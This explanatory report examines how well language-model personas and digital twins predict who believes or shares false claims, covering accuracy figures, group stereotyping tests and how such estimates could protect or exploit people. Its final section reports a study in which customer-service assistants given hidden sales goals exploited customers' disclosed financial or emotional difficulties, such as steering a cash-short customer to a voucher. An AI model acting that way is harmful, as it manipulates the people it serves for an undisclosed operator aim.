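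Each profile gave the person's demographics, attitudes and habits, such as political leaning and use of social media. It also described the people they talked to. The health profiles, for example, gave each contact's age, education and politics. The researchers instructed a model to answer as the person described, and asked about belief and sharing in separate prompts. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4.1-fast, the open model OLMo-3.1 and three versions of GPT. The 13 set-ups differed in the model and in whether it reasoned before answering.

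Each person had one score for belief and one for sharing, each averaged over the claims. The table shows how well the models' scores ranked people. Everyone in a survey judged the same claims, so a model without a profile would have had no basis for ranking them.

| Survey and outcome | All 13 set-ups combined | Average of single set-ups | Formula fitted to people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, belief | 0.244 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
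| Climate, belief | 0.293 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Korean politics, belief | 0.316 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Health, sharing | 0.279 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Climate, sharing | 0.154 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Korean politics, sharing | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The combined figures apparently come from averaging the 13 model answers for each person, then comparing that average with the person's own answer. They are higher than the average of the separate correlations because averaging the answers partly cancels out errors specific to one set-up. A single model is likely to give a lower figure, and results vary widely between models. For beliefs about Korean politics, the correlation was 0.434 for GPT-5.1 and −0.019 for one version of OLMo.

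The last column shows how well a simple formula did with the same profiles. Choi and colleagues fitted it to some participants' real answers and tested it on others. The column gives the square roots of the explained variance they report, whereas the models' figures are rank correlations, so the comparison is rough. For beliefs about health and climate, the models came close to the formula without having seen any real answers, so the profiles probably contained little more that they could have used. For sharing, the models did much worse than the formula, which shows that they failed to use most of the information in the profiles about who shares false claims.

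The paper's appendix reports a correlation of 0.669 for DeepSeek-V3 on sharing climate claims with one version of the prompt. This figure is probably a misprint and should not be used as a finding. The other set-ups with that prompt gave correlations between about 0.09 and 0.17, and DeepSeek-V3 gave 0.131 and 0.149 with the two other prompts.

The appendix also contains a real case in which a model closely matched the distribution of answers but could not tell who was more likely to share. For sharing in the Korean survey, Grok-4.1-fast without reasoning came closer to the true mix of answers than any other set-up with the original prompt, as measured by earth mover's distance. Shifting its answers by an average of 2% of the scale would have reproduced the real distribution. A chart of the two distributions would look like strong evidence for the model, but its between-person correlation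 was 0.016.

All of the claims in these surveys were false, so even an accurate ranking would not measure how well people tell true claims from false ones. The claim that the Paris climate treaty hurts the United States and is useless for protecting the environment was also partly an opinion. Agreement with it may reflect political views more than a failure to spot a falsehood.

### People who are too predictable

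The models also made the link between profiles and answers far too strong. Choi and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to the simulated answers and measured how much of the variation the profiles explained (R²). For health beliefs, R² was 0.831 in the simulated answers and 0.069 in the real ones. For the other outcomes, it ranged from 0.580 to 0.862 in the simulated answers and from 0.042 to 0.228 in the real ones.

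Part of this gap arises because the simulated answers were averages over 13 set-ups, which removes much of their random variation, while each person answered only once. But noise in people's answers cannot explain most of the gap. If health beliefs were about as stable as scores on the Misinformation Susceptibility Test, which had a retest correlation of 0.58, removing the noise would raise 0.069 only to about 0.12 (0.069 ÷ 0.58). People with the same profile differ more than the simulated answers do, as was probably the case with Pratelli and Petrocchi's personas.

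Belief and sharing were also more strongly correlated in the simulated answers than in people's answers. In people, the correlations were 0.606 for health, 0.418 for climate and 0.342 for Korean politics. In the simulated answers to the original prompt, they were 0.925, 0.956 and 0.749, even though the models answered the two questions separately. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found a similar tendency in a 68-item questionnaire, where the average correlation between items was 0.22 for people and 0.36 for the median language model. A separate estimate of whether Ruth would share the vaccine headline may therefore add very little to the estimate of whether she would believe it.

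The models' answers depended little on social contacts. Leaving contacts out of the formula made its predictions of real answers clearly worse but barely changed its predictions of simulated answers. Moving the contacts from the beginning of the prompt to the end made little difference. In about 42,600 explanations of their answers, the models mentioned political leaning and trust in science most often, and contacts much less. A search of OLMo's training text found that trust in science, use of social media and health literacy often appeared together with false information. This is consistent with models relying on the causes that people write about most, but doesn't prove that they do. A model's estimate for Ruth might hardly reflect her cousin Linda, who forwards her articles, even if Linda has considerable influence on what Ruth believes.

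### A mega-study of digital twins

Digital twins contain far more information about a person than these profiles do. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether the extra information makes twins better at predicting answers to new questions. A total of 1,784 people from Twin-2K-500 took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as politics, privacy, hiring and news. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, which had taken about two and a half hours to collect.

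| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Between-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's answers, including demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 when it had no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. Giving it hundreds of a person's answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that is not statistically reliable, but raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. Even without a profile, the correlation was above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question. Part of the 0.197 may therefore come from differences between the questions rather than from knowledge of the person.

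Twins can rank people better without getting closer to their answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who choose 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model that uses only demographics might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. In one of the studies, about feeling a lack of control, the full twins raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

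The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by 0.175 from the answers of the model without a profile and by 0.252 from those of the people they represented. They were closest to the answers based on demographics, which Peng and colleagues see as a sign of stereotyping. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found even less variation on two questionnaires about work, where the median model's spread was 0.55 and 0.47 times that of people. Zhang and Ma's models also tended to overestimate people with low scores and underestimate people with high ones. Such estimates are therefore likely to make an exceptionally susceptible person look fairly ordinary.

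The information about each person may limit how accurate the estimates can be, though newer models might do better. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models, and the best correlation in any version was 0.232. They then trained a conventional prediction program on other people's real answers to each new question, together with the same information about each person. Even with answers from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given none of those answers, did as well as the program did with about 180 people's. A more powerful model cannot extract information that the earlier answers do not contain, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no set of inputs captures a person completely.

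More relevant information could raise that limit. When Zhang and Ma predicted personality, using only a selection of closely related answers worked nearly as well as using everything known about the person. For susceptibility, the equivalent might be Ruth's ratings of several dozen other headlines about health. Borah, Khan and colleagues used two judgments per person.

### The twins and false headlines

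One of the 19 studies was about sharing false information. In it, 1,003 people and their twins rated from 1 to 6 how likely they were to share 16 entertaining headlines, half of them false. Some participants first judged the accuracy of two other headlines, and others first said whether they thought it important to share only accurate content. Earlier research had found that such reminders made people more selective about political news.

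These reminders had no reliable effect on the people in this study, but they clearly affected the twins. The difference between the twins' ratings for true and false headlines grew by 0.61 points after they judged accuracy, and by 0.44 after they were asked about its importance. The twins were also more willing to share in general. Without a reminder, the average rating for false headlines was about 2.8 for people and 3.1 for twins. Many people chose the bottom of the scale, while the twins' answers clustered around the middle.

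The twins' answers followed the published finding instead of their human counterparts' behaviour. Peng and colleagues saw the same tendency in other studies that resembled well-known experiments, and they suspect the models had learned the results from their training text. The headlines may have made the finding easier to reproduce, because the false ones came with sources such as Reddit and the true ones with sources such as the BBC. A twin could become more selective after a reminder by favouring reputable names. In another of the studies, which varied the features of articles that people might share, the trustworthiness of the source influenced the twins' choices but not people's.

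The analysis of the 16 headlines compares group averages and gives no between-person correlation, so it does not show whether the twins' answers could be used to identify the people most likely to share. There is reason to expect a low correlation, because correlations across the project were lower for outcomes where one answer is more socially acceptable, and the researchers put this study in that category. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate it.

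### Why the "1,000 people" study reported higher figures

A better-known study seems to contradict these results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A model then received each transcript and answered other questions as that person, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and backgrounds. The researchers reported 85% accuracy.

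The 85% figure is the twins' accuracy divided by people's own consistency. The twins gave the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, and people gave the same answer as before 81.25% of the time when they repeated the survey two weeks later. Adjusting for people's inconsistency is reasonable, but the ratio looks high even for methods that use no information about the individual. In a revised version of the paper, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and also reported how often the most common answer to each question is right.

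| Method | Same answer as the person | Divided by people's own consistency (79.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer every time | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A program that gives everyone the same answers would therefore score 75% on the measure behind the headline figure. Twin-2K-500 has a similar ratio. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the dataset's twins reach 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. In the mega-study, however, twins from the same dataset only weakly predicted how people ranked relative to one another.

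The two projects also calculate correlations differently. Peng and colleagues compare different people's answers to the same question, whereas, as they point out, Park and colleagues compare the same person's answers to different questions. In the revised paper, demographics alone gave a correlation of 0.73 for the Big Five personality traits, although the average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if the model had predicted the average for everyone. Most people probably rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model can get this pattern right for nearly anyone.

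The interviews also contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Learning about a person this way is legitimate, but Ruth's account of her life is unlikely to mention how she would react to a headline she has never seen.

Part of the result holds despite these objections. Adding interviews and survey answers raised accuracy by more than 12 percentage points over demographics, closing about two thirds of the gap to people's consistency with their own answers. Twins given this information agreed with the person on 73% of questions and with a model given no information about the person on 64%. Twins based on demographics agreed with them on 61% and 75%, respectively. Rich information can therefore move a model's answers away from its defaults and towards the individual's, at least on questions about attitudes and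 background.

The same information did not help the twins predict behaviour. Participants also played games in which they divided or risked real money, and none of the twins predicted their choices better than guessing the average choice would have. Sharing a headline is also a behaviour, so success with survey questions may not carry over to it. Neither version of the study tested whether the twins could predict who believes or shares false claims.

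### What a correlation of 0.25 means for one person

The correlations for belief in the three surveys were close to 0.25 when Choi and colleagues combined all the set-ups. Suppose a model achieves that correlation for 1,000 people, and both the predicted and the true scores follow a bell curve. If an organisation flags the 100 people with the highest predictions, about 19 of them would truly be among the 100 most susceptible, compared with 10 if it had picked people at random.

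| Between-person correlation | Flagged people who truly belong to the top tenth |
|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 10 of 100 |
| 0.20 | 17 of 100 |
| 0.25 | 19 of 100 |
| 0.50 | 32 of 100 |
| 0.76 | about 52 of 100 |

Of the 100 people the model flags, 19 are in the most susceptible tenth, nearly twice as many as random selection would be expected to find. The other 81 are flagged wrongly, and the model misses 81 people who are in that tenth. About a third of the people it flags are less susceptible than average, so if Ruth is on the list, she is more likely to be below average than in the top tenth.

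The last row of the table uses 0.76, which is roughly the ceiling for predicting a single sitting of the Misinformation Susceptibility Test. Even at that value, about half of the flags would be wrong because people's answers change from one sitting to the next.

### Averages over large groups

A weak ranking of individuals can still be useful for comparing groups, because random errors cancel out in an average. With a correlation of 0.25, the flagged tenth is on average 0.44 standard deviations more susceptible than the population. On the 20-headline test, that would be about one and a half headlines. A researcher who compares 1,000 flagged people with 1,000 others would see this difference clearly, although most of the flags are wrong.

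In the mega-study, the twins' average answer differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues estimate that the average answer of about ten real people would be equally accurate. Adding thousands more twins would not improve the result, because errors that all the twins share do not cancel out.

Models are better at comparing questions with one another. In the mega-study's data, the twins' average answers correlated with people's at 0.774 across 133 questions, according to *Item-Mean Surrogates*. If this carries over to false claims, a fact-checking team could use a model to choose which of 50 rumours to address first, without needing anyone's profile.

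Methods that improve one measure can make another worse. Choi and colleagues ranked people more accurately by combining the answers of several set-ups. When *Plausible but Not Valid* averaged answers across its models, the result resembled people's answers less than any single model's did, because averaging removed most of the differences between respondents. An estimate that ranks people well may therefore misstate how many people in a town believe a claim.

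### Checks for a credible estimate

Anyone who supplies the 0.7 estimate for Ruth should be able to show a test of the method on people like her who answered the same kind of question themselves. If the estimate concerns sharing, a test of belief is not enough. The people and claims in the test must not have been used to develop the method, and the test should include true claims as well as false ones.

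The main result to request is the between-person correlation for each claim, with its margin of error. In the climate survey, with 377 people, chance alone could shift the correlation of 0.293 by about 0.09 in either direction. The supplier should also report how well the same model does with no information about the person and with demographics alone, and how well a simple formula does with the same attributes. If the full persona does no better than demographics, the estimate is a group prior, however many details about Ruth the prompt contained. Retesting the same people shows how much accuracy is possible. Anyone who plans to flag individuals also needs to know how many of the flags were correct.

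An estimate of 0.7 can be read as a probability only if about 70 of every 100 people who receive it accept the claim. Likewise, about 20 of every 100 people who receive a 0.2 should accept it. A model whose estimates cluster around the middle can rank people correctly and still fail this check.

The supplier should also repeat the estimate with another model, different wording and a different order of attributes. If Ruth's estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.4 when the prompt mentions her politics last, the change in the prompt caused the drop, because the information about Ruth is the same.

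## Unequal errors and stereotypes across groups

A method can pass these checks on average and still produce worse estimates for some groups than for others. Three such problems need separate tests. The method may rank graduates well but rank people who left school early badly. It may give everyone in towns like Ruth's a score that is too high. Or its score for Ruth may depend on the word "rural" and not on most of the other information in her profile.

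| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| Lower accuracy: the model ranks people in one group less well | Compare the between-person correlation within each group |
| Shifted scores: the model rates a whole group too high or too low | Subtract people's average answer from the average prediction, group by group |
| Judgment by label: the prediction depends on the name of the group | Swap the attribute in the persona, keep everything else and count the changed predictions |

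Only the swap test works without people's own answers.

### How a shift changes who is flagged

Suppose groups A and B are equally susceptible to false information. Within each group, a model's scores have a correlation of 0.25 with actual susceptibility, but the model rates everyone in group B half a standard deviation too high. An organisation then sets a threshold that flags 10% of group A. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, this threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above A's average score but only 0.78 above B's, so it flags about 22% of group B.

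| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within the group | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| People flagged | 100 | 217 |
| Flagged and truly in the most susceptible tenth | 19 | 36 |
| Flagged wrongly | 81 | 181 |

Of the 900 people in each group who are outside the most susceptible tenth, the model wrongly flags 9% in group A and 20% in group B. If flagged people are penalized, most of those wrongly penalized are in group B. If they are given useful help, more of the susceptible people who go without it are in group A, because the model misses 81 of that group's 100 most susceptible members, compared with 64 of group B's.

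An auditor who checked only the correlations would find nothing wrong here. The unequal number of flags doesn't prove a shift either, because group B might really be half a standard deviation more susceptible. The only way to find out is to compare the estimates with people's own answers.

### Gaps in inferred profiles

Peters and Matz found shifts this large. On their questionnaires, women scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than men on agreeableness. In the scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from Facebook posts, the difference was about 0.9 standard deviations (both figures calculated from the paper's test statistics). On neuroticism, women rated themselves about 0.4 standard deviations higher than men did, but the inferred scores showed no significant difference.

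According to the paper's abstract, the inferences were more accurate for women and younger people on several traits. For gender, the difference was in how far the inferred scores were from people's own. Both models made larger errors for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, while GPT-4 made larger errors for women on extraversion. Correlations between inferred scores and people's own did not differ significantly between men and women, so the main problem seems to be a shift in the inferred scores rather than a less accurate ranking of men.

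The evidence on age is weaker. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on two traits and smaller ones on a third, and GPT-4's errors showed no difference by age. "Older" also meant only the upper half of a sample with an average age of 24.

If a model misjudges a trait for a group, the error can carry over into its estimate of that group's susceptibility. In the study by Pratelli and Petrocchi, GPT-4o's personas judged news much better when they were more agreeable. If a model underrates men's agreeableness and builds personas from that estimate, men will look more susceptible than women. In the large web study, however, men scored highest on average of any gender group.

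Alizadeh and colleagues found that, on 1,384 real accounts, GPT-4o was significantly worse at identifying the politics of conservatives than of liberals or moderates. Because of how the researchers merged categories, "conservative" here means only people who called themselves strongly conservative. On the same accounts, o3 was clearly better at identifying men's gender than women's. On the 27 artificial accounts, GPT-4o again did worse with conservatives, o3 did worse with liberals, and Llama-3-8B-Web recognised no conservatives and no women.

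An auditor needs to know both how many conservatives a model labels correctly and how many of the people it labels conservative really are. The first measure alone can mislead, because a program that labels everyone male is right about every man. Labeling errors can also make a group look less susceptible than it is. A conservative whom GPT-4o mistakes for a moderate receives the group prior for moderates, which would be too low if conservatives really are more susceptible.

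### Whom digital twins fit worst

In the mega-study of digital twins, accuracy still differed between groups even though each twin drew on hundreds of a person's answers. Peng and colleagues calculated each twin's accuracy across all outcomes, then trained a program to predict that accuracy from the person's answers to 14 demographic questions. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. They propose charting predicted accuracy against each characteristic. A flat line would mean that the twins represent all groups equally well.

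The twins' tendency to give middling answers could explain part of the pattern. Their answers varied less than people's, and people with moderate views probably choose the middle of the scale more often. A twin's answer can therefore be close to a moderate person's even if the twin has no special information about that person. Comparing correlations within each group would help to distinguish this effect from a better model of moderate people.

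Another likely cause is that the twins tended to answer all factual questions correctly, which would make them least accurate for people who know less about the subject. With false headlines, this could make the most susceptible people appear less susceptible than they are.

The evidence that the twins stereotype people is less direct, because it rests on how close their answers were to those of personas built from only 14 demographic details. The two sets of answers differed by 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1, about half the difference between the twins' answers and the real people's. But the twins' prompts also contained those 14 details, so some similarity is inevitable. A persona built from 14 of the person's other answers might have been just as close. A stronger test would change only the demographic details and keep all of the person's other answers.

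The twins were also more likely than people to believe that others are fair and can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for universal healthcare, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. They found targeted advertising less intrusive. Even if such a shift is the same for everyone, it causes larger errors for some groups. For example, shifting every answer towards support for a healthcare tax makes the twins more accurate for supporters and less accurate for opponents. The twins' between-person correlations were also lower on political outcomes than on others.

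### Swapping one attribute

*BELIEFSIM* tests directly whether a group label changes a prediction. Borah, Khan and colleagues gave seven models personas with a single attribute, such as "female", and asked them to predict whether that person would judge a claim true or false. They then changed the attribute to its opposite, kept the claim the same and recorded how often the prediction changed (the flip rate).

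A flip may be justified if the two groups respond differently to the claim. The researchers therefore repeated the test on a balanced subset, in which both groups had given the same mix of answers to each claim. Suppose 70% of women and 70% of men rejected a headline. A model that predicts rejection for women and belief for men is correct for 70% of the women but only 30% of the men. Knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their answer in this subset, so a flip cannot improve the predictions.

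Each cell below gives the flip rate on all claims, followed by the rate on the balanced subset.

| Model | Gender | Rural or urban | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0%, 2% | 1%, 0% | 0%, 3% | 1%, 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0%, 1% | 1%, 1% | 1%, 3% | 2%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4%, 3% | 2%, 8% | 1%, 0% | 2%, 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2%, 8% | 8%, 13% | 1%, 0% | 2%, 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10%, 8% | 6%, 5% | 12%, 3% | 13%, 17% |
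| DeepSeek-7B | 6%, 7% | 13%, 18% | 10%, 3% | 23%, 25% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2%, 8% | 8%, 6% | 11%, 14% | 32%, 33% |

Llama-3-8B changed about a third of its predictions when the persona's only attribute switched between having and not having finished high school. These changes were about as frequent on the balanced claims as on the rest, which suggests that the model was not responding to real differences between the groups. Adding demographic labels slightly lowered its agreement with participants, from 93.3% to 91.7% on the MIST headlines and from 57.5% to 56.9% on the PANDORA rumours.

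However, the balanced subset is very small. The education percentages are consistent with a set of only 36 predictions. Llama-3-8B's 33% would then be 12 flips, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. An observed rate of 0% would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. With so few people, two groups may also have given the same mix of answers by chance, even if they differ in the wider population.

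Borah, Khan and colleagues acknowledge that flips do not always mean stereotyping. Some models change their answers when the same prompt is repeated, so an auditor should subtract that rate first. A flip rate also doesn't show the direction of the changes. Suppose there are 12 flips. If all of them make people with less schooling look more gullible, the model has shifted that group's scores. If six go each way, the label makes individual predictions unstable but doesn't change the group's average.

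A low flip rate can also be misleading, because a model that ignores the persona never flips but cannot distinguish between people. A probability can change a lot without crossing the line between "true" and "false". After the researchers trained a small additional network on top of Qwen2.5-14B, removing or altering the cue in a later test flipped none of its predictions but still moved its probabilities by four percentage points on average. For an estimate such as Ruth's 0.7, the change in probability is more useful than the flip rate.

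The models' explanations do not reliably show what changed their predictions. All 36 of Mistral-7B's explanations for the balanced claims mentioned education, and one included the stereotype that a person without a completed education is less able to make an informed judgment. Yet swapping education flipped none of the model's predictions on those claims, so the stereotype apparently did not decide them.

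In a further test, the researchers removed 70% of the survey beliefs from each prompt and checked whether adding a demographic label helped make up for the missing information. The label changed up to 12% of a model's predictions. Accuracy rose for some models and fell for others. Most of the losses occurred when the label described education or living area.

None of these tests swapped political party, which may affect an estimate about Ruth more than any of the four attributes. They also changed one attribute at a time, so they could miss a stereotype that appears only when a persona is old, rural and female at once.

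### Which claims researchers test

Measuring a shift requires a fair standard, but people's answers depend on which claims researchers show them. Suppose Democrats and Republicans are equally susceptible, each believing 40% of the false headlines that suit their own side and 20% of those that do not. If 14 of a test's 20 false headlines suit Republicans and 6 suit Democrats, Republicans will believe 6.8 of them on average (14 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.2) and Democrats 5.2. A model that learned from these results would rate Republicans as more susceptible, and checking it against the same headlines would not reveal the error.

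There is good evidence that this does not explain the whole party gap. With the invented rates above, the two false headlines in the Misinformation Susceptibility Test that disparage the left would produce a gap of only 0.4 headlines, while the most liberal and most conservative participants in the web study differed by 2.5. Sultan and colleagues also accounted for how well each headline suited the participant's politics, and Republicans still had clearly lower truth sensitivity. They suggest that Republicans and Democrats live in different information environments, and cite evidence that Republicans see more articles from unreliable websites.

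Large gaps also appear on statements that name no party. In a nationally representative American survey, *The MAGA movement and political violence in 2024*, 40.2% of Republicans who support Donald Trump's MAGA movement strongly agreed that some organisation deliberately and secretly spreads certain diseases, compared with 9.6% of people who were neither Republicans nor MAGA supporters. This compares one wing of a party with everyone outside it, so the gap between ordinary Republicans and Democrats is probably smaller. A Democrat was president at the time, which may also matter. According to the review *Searching for General Model of Conspiracy Theories*, people on the losing side of politics tend to believe such theories more than winners do.

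Ryan and Aziz (2020) describe theories that would explain a real difference by tracing conservatism partly to psychological needs that also affect how people weigh evidence. Some of the studies they cite found conservatives less scientifically literate and less inclined to reflect on a first answer. They attribute the opposing view to Smallpage and colleagues, who hold that neither party is generally more prone to conspiracy theories and that which party is more prone to believe a given theory depends on its content.

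*Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs* (de Gourville, Douglas and Sutton, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the choice of claims matters. It measured the same people's belief in two kinds of conspiracy theory. "Denialist" theories allege that scientists exaggerate climate change, for example to get funding. "Warmist" theories allege that industry and its allies play it down, for example to protect oil profits by spreading the idea that it is a hoax. The table shows how strongly each kind of belief correlated with conservatism in two American samples. The last row is calculated from the paper's correlations.

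| Claims | 228 people | 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| Denialist theories | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Warmist theories | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| Conspiracy theories unrelated to climate | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Equal mix of denialist and warmist | 0.18 | 0.25 |

A researcher who used only denialist theories would conclude that conservatives are far more susceptible, and one who used only warmist theories would conclude the opposite. With an equal mix, conservatives still appear more susceptible, but by a much smaller margin.

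However, an equal mix is fair only if both kinds of theory are equally false, and de Gourville and colleagues point out that they are not. Denialist theories contradict most scientific findings. Warmist theories often appeal to documented financial ties between the fossil fuel industry and universities, so some people who agree with them may be partly right. Balancing a test by party could therefore mean treating a well-supported claim as false.

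Someone has to decide what counts as false, and people on opposite sides often disagree. Appel, Pan and Roberts discuss this "fact gap" as one explanation for why Democrats and Republicans disagree about what platforms should remove. The disagreement matters less for a claim that evidence can settle, such as the one about toxic vaccines, than for one that is partly a political opinion. An auditor can ask for the evidence behind each label and check whether the gap between groups remains when the disputed claims are left out.

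Researchers can also let an algorithm choose the claims they test. *A New Approach to Measuring Belief in Misinfo* describes four studies in which an algorithm, fixed in advance, picked popular articles within 48 hours of publication. Participants rated the false ones as true 33.2% of the time, substantially more than in earlier research. Selecting articles this way prevents researchers from choosing items that suit a theory, but if the popular false stories of a given week mostly favour one side, the test items will too.

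The same claims can produce different group gaps in different countries. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* (2020) found that right-wing politics was associated with greater belief in false claims in Ireland, Spain and Mexico, but not reliably in Britain or the United States after adjusting for other characteristics. Older people were less susceptible in four of these countries and more susceptible in Mexico. A model that applied the usual American age pattern to Mexicans would shift their scores in the wrong direction.

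To raise Ruth's estimate because she is a Republican, the supplier therefore needs evidence that Republicans are more likely than others to accept this headline, or at least similar ones about vaccines. The general gap between the parties is not the right evidence for this.

### Removing the label

Deleting gender, age and party from the prompt would bring the flip rate for those labels to zero, but it would not necessarily remove the shift, because other information can stand in for them. Peters and Matz never told the models a user's gender, yet the agreeableness scores the models inferred differed between men and women far more than the questionnaire scores did. A name can also reveal gender, so a prompt that omits "woman" but keeps the name Ruth still suggests the person's gender.

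Beliefs can also fully replace a group label. *BELIEFSIM* gave its personas the typical survey answers of a group. These answers differed between older and younger Americans on about a quarter of the 126 questions, and between men and women on about an eighth, so anyone with the full list could work out the group. Removing the label "older" from such a persona but keeping the beliefs therefore leaves the group prior in place.

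By contrast, beliefs that Ruth expressed herself, such as her complaints about drug companies, are evidence about her, even though they may be more common in her party. A Democrat who made the same complaints should get much the same estimate. An auditor can check this by changing the party and the complaints one at a time. Changing the complaints should affect the estimate more.

Removing demographic labels from the prompt probably reduces accuracy only slightly if the prompt already contains beliefs. Borah, Khan and colleagues found that adding demographics to beliefs improved agreement with participants by only 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. But whoever checks the results still needs to know each person's group to measure a shift between groups. Correcting the shift also requires the labels. If a test on real people shows that a model rates rural residents half a standard deviation too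 high, the supplier can subtract that amount from their scores, where discrimination law allows it, but only if it knows which people are rural residents.

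## Using the estimates to protect people or to exploit them

Ruth's estimate affects her only when someone acts on it. A health service could use her score of 0.7 to decide how to talk to her about vaccines, and a seller of fake remedies could use it to decide to contact her. The scores probably rank individuals poorly, but the seller loses almost nothing by contacting the wrong person.

### Asking before correcting

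A system that corrects false health claims can ask Ruth what she thinks instead of estimating it from her posts. Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, designed one that starts without knowing the user's health literacy (how well they understand and use health information) or how firmly they hold the false belief. Each has three levels, which makes nine kinds of user. At every turn the system either asks a question or gives its correction. It learns to ask only when

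expected quality after asking − quality of answering now > c × n

n is the number of questions the system has already asked, and c is the penalty for a question, set at 0.01 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the system has asked Ruth two questions and its answer would now score 0.60. If one more question would probably raise the score to 0.70, the system asks it, because the gain of 0.10 exceeds the penalty of 0.02. If the gain would be only 0.01, the system answers.

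The main experiment used simulated users. One language model played the nine kinds of user, and another scored the corrections for how well they suited the user, how clear their evidence was and how useful their advice was. After a penalty for asking questions was subtracted, corrections given immediately scored 0.53 to 0.64, depending on the model and the set of claims. Asking a fixed number of questions first raised the scores to between 0.68 and 0.72. The new system scored 0.71 to 0.73 with about 30% fewer turns. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking questions, and learning when to stop mainly saved time.

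Song and colleagues conclude that adapting to the user did not make the corrections less reliable, but their results support this for Llama and not for Gemma. With Llama, 6–8% of the new system's answers contained a factual error, compared with 7–13% after fixed questions. With Gemma, the error rate rose from 1–3% to 8–14%. A health service would have to check the error rate with its own model, since a well-adapted correction that contains a new falsehood could do more harm than an accurate but poorly adapted one.

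The scores also measure how well a correction suits a user, not whether anyone stopped believing the claim. Six real people compared the new system with the fixed-question version and preferred the new one in 79.7% of cases. One of them, who had low health literacy and a strong false belief, preferred the fixed-question version because it was easier to follow, less confrontational and less reliant on official authority. One person is weak evidence, but in the simulation, users like this one had some of the largest gains.

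Asking Ruth has an advantage that the scores do not measure, because she can see the question, refuse to answer it or correct a wrong impression. She cannot do any of this if a model has already profiled her from old posts.

### A personalised source among other people

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,265 real people around the 2024 American presidential election. Participants rated true and false political statements on a five-point scale. The control group then saw three other participants' responses, while the treatment group saw two, plus a message from a language model that had been told whether the statement was true. A program had predicted each person's preferred news sources and style of argument, and the model used news articles to write a message that matched them.

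Beliefs moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on average in the treatment group and 0.10 in the control group. (One of the paper's tables has the two labels swapped.) The difference is about half a standard deviation and was similar across demographic groups. About 70% of the treatment group chose to follow the bot at least once, and they also tended to follow people with more accurate beliefs.

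The title credits personalised models, but the experiment cannot show that personalisation helped because no group saw a well-sourced message written for everyone. Such a message might have worked just as well against the opinions of three strangers. Proma and colleagues point out that a malicious bot built in the same way could spread false information.

### Replies to customers who disclose a vulnerability

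An assistant can exploit people without a profile of them, because people often mention their difficulties when they ask for help. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied shopping and service assistants whose operators had given them a hidden sales goal. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts when it had no hidden goal, but when it had one, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as a reason.

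The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models to invented customers in 540 situations. Each customer either disclosed a vulnerability or stated the opposite, such as having plenty of money. They compared how much the hidden goal increased exploitation in the two cases. For example, the goal might raise the share of replies that exploit the customer's statement from 2% to 20% for people short of money, and from 1% to 9% for those with plenty of money. The effect of the vulnerability would then be (20 − 2) − (9 − 1) = 10 percentage points.

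| What the customer disclosed | Extra exploitation, nine open models |
|---|---|
| Financial strain | 10.4 points |
| Emotional distress | 6.7 points |
| Nobody to talk to | No reliable effect |
| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 points |

Of the things customers disclosed, knowing little is the closest to susceptibility to false claims, and the assistants exploited customers who said they knew little less than those who said they knew a lot. The models differed greatly. The newest Gemini model tested exploited financial strain 21.6 points more than financial comfort, while GPT-5.4-mini exploited strain less than comfort. GPT-6.1-sol followed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so developers can build models that largely refuse to exploit customers. Such a safeguard protects every customer without identifying the vulnerable ones.

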